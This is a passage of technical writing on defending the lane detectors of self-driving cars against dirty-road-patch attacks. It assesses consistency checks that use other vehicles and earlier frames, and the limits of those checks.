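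The paths of other vehicles could provide independent evidence too. If the detected lane bends left while the car ahead drives straight, the detector may be wrong. But the car ahead may instead be changing lanes or leaving the road, so this check would raise false alarms. It would help little in the situations chosen for the dirty road patch, where the road was clear for at least five seconds ahead, or about 100 m at 45 mph. Jing and colleagues suggested using oncoming traffic to recognise the wrong side of the road, but they did not test the idea against any attack.

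A car can compare the detected lane with earlier frames without relying on other vehicles or an extra sensor. If the detector reports the bend y = 0.001x² in every frame but the car drives straight for 20 m, the first frame places the middle of the lane 0.4 m to the left of the car's present position, while the latest frame places it directly under the car. This contradiction exposes the false bend. But if the car has followed the bend, it is 0.4 m further left, where the first frame placed the lane, so the two positions match and the check misses the false bend.

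The comparison therefore works best before the steering responds, or when the stored frames include some from before the attack. The seven frames that Jiao and colleagues stored cover only 7 m of driving at 20 m/s. Storing three seconds of frames would cover 60 m, but an error of 1° in the car's measured rotation would then misplace the remembered lane by about a metre. An attacker who knew about the comparison could also make the bend grow gradually, although that would require a longer patch and give the driver more time to react.
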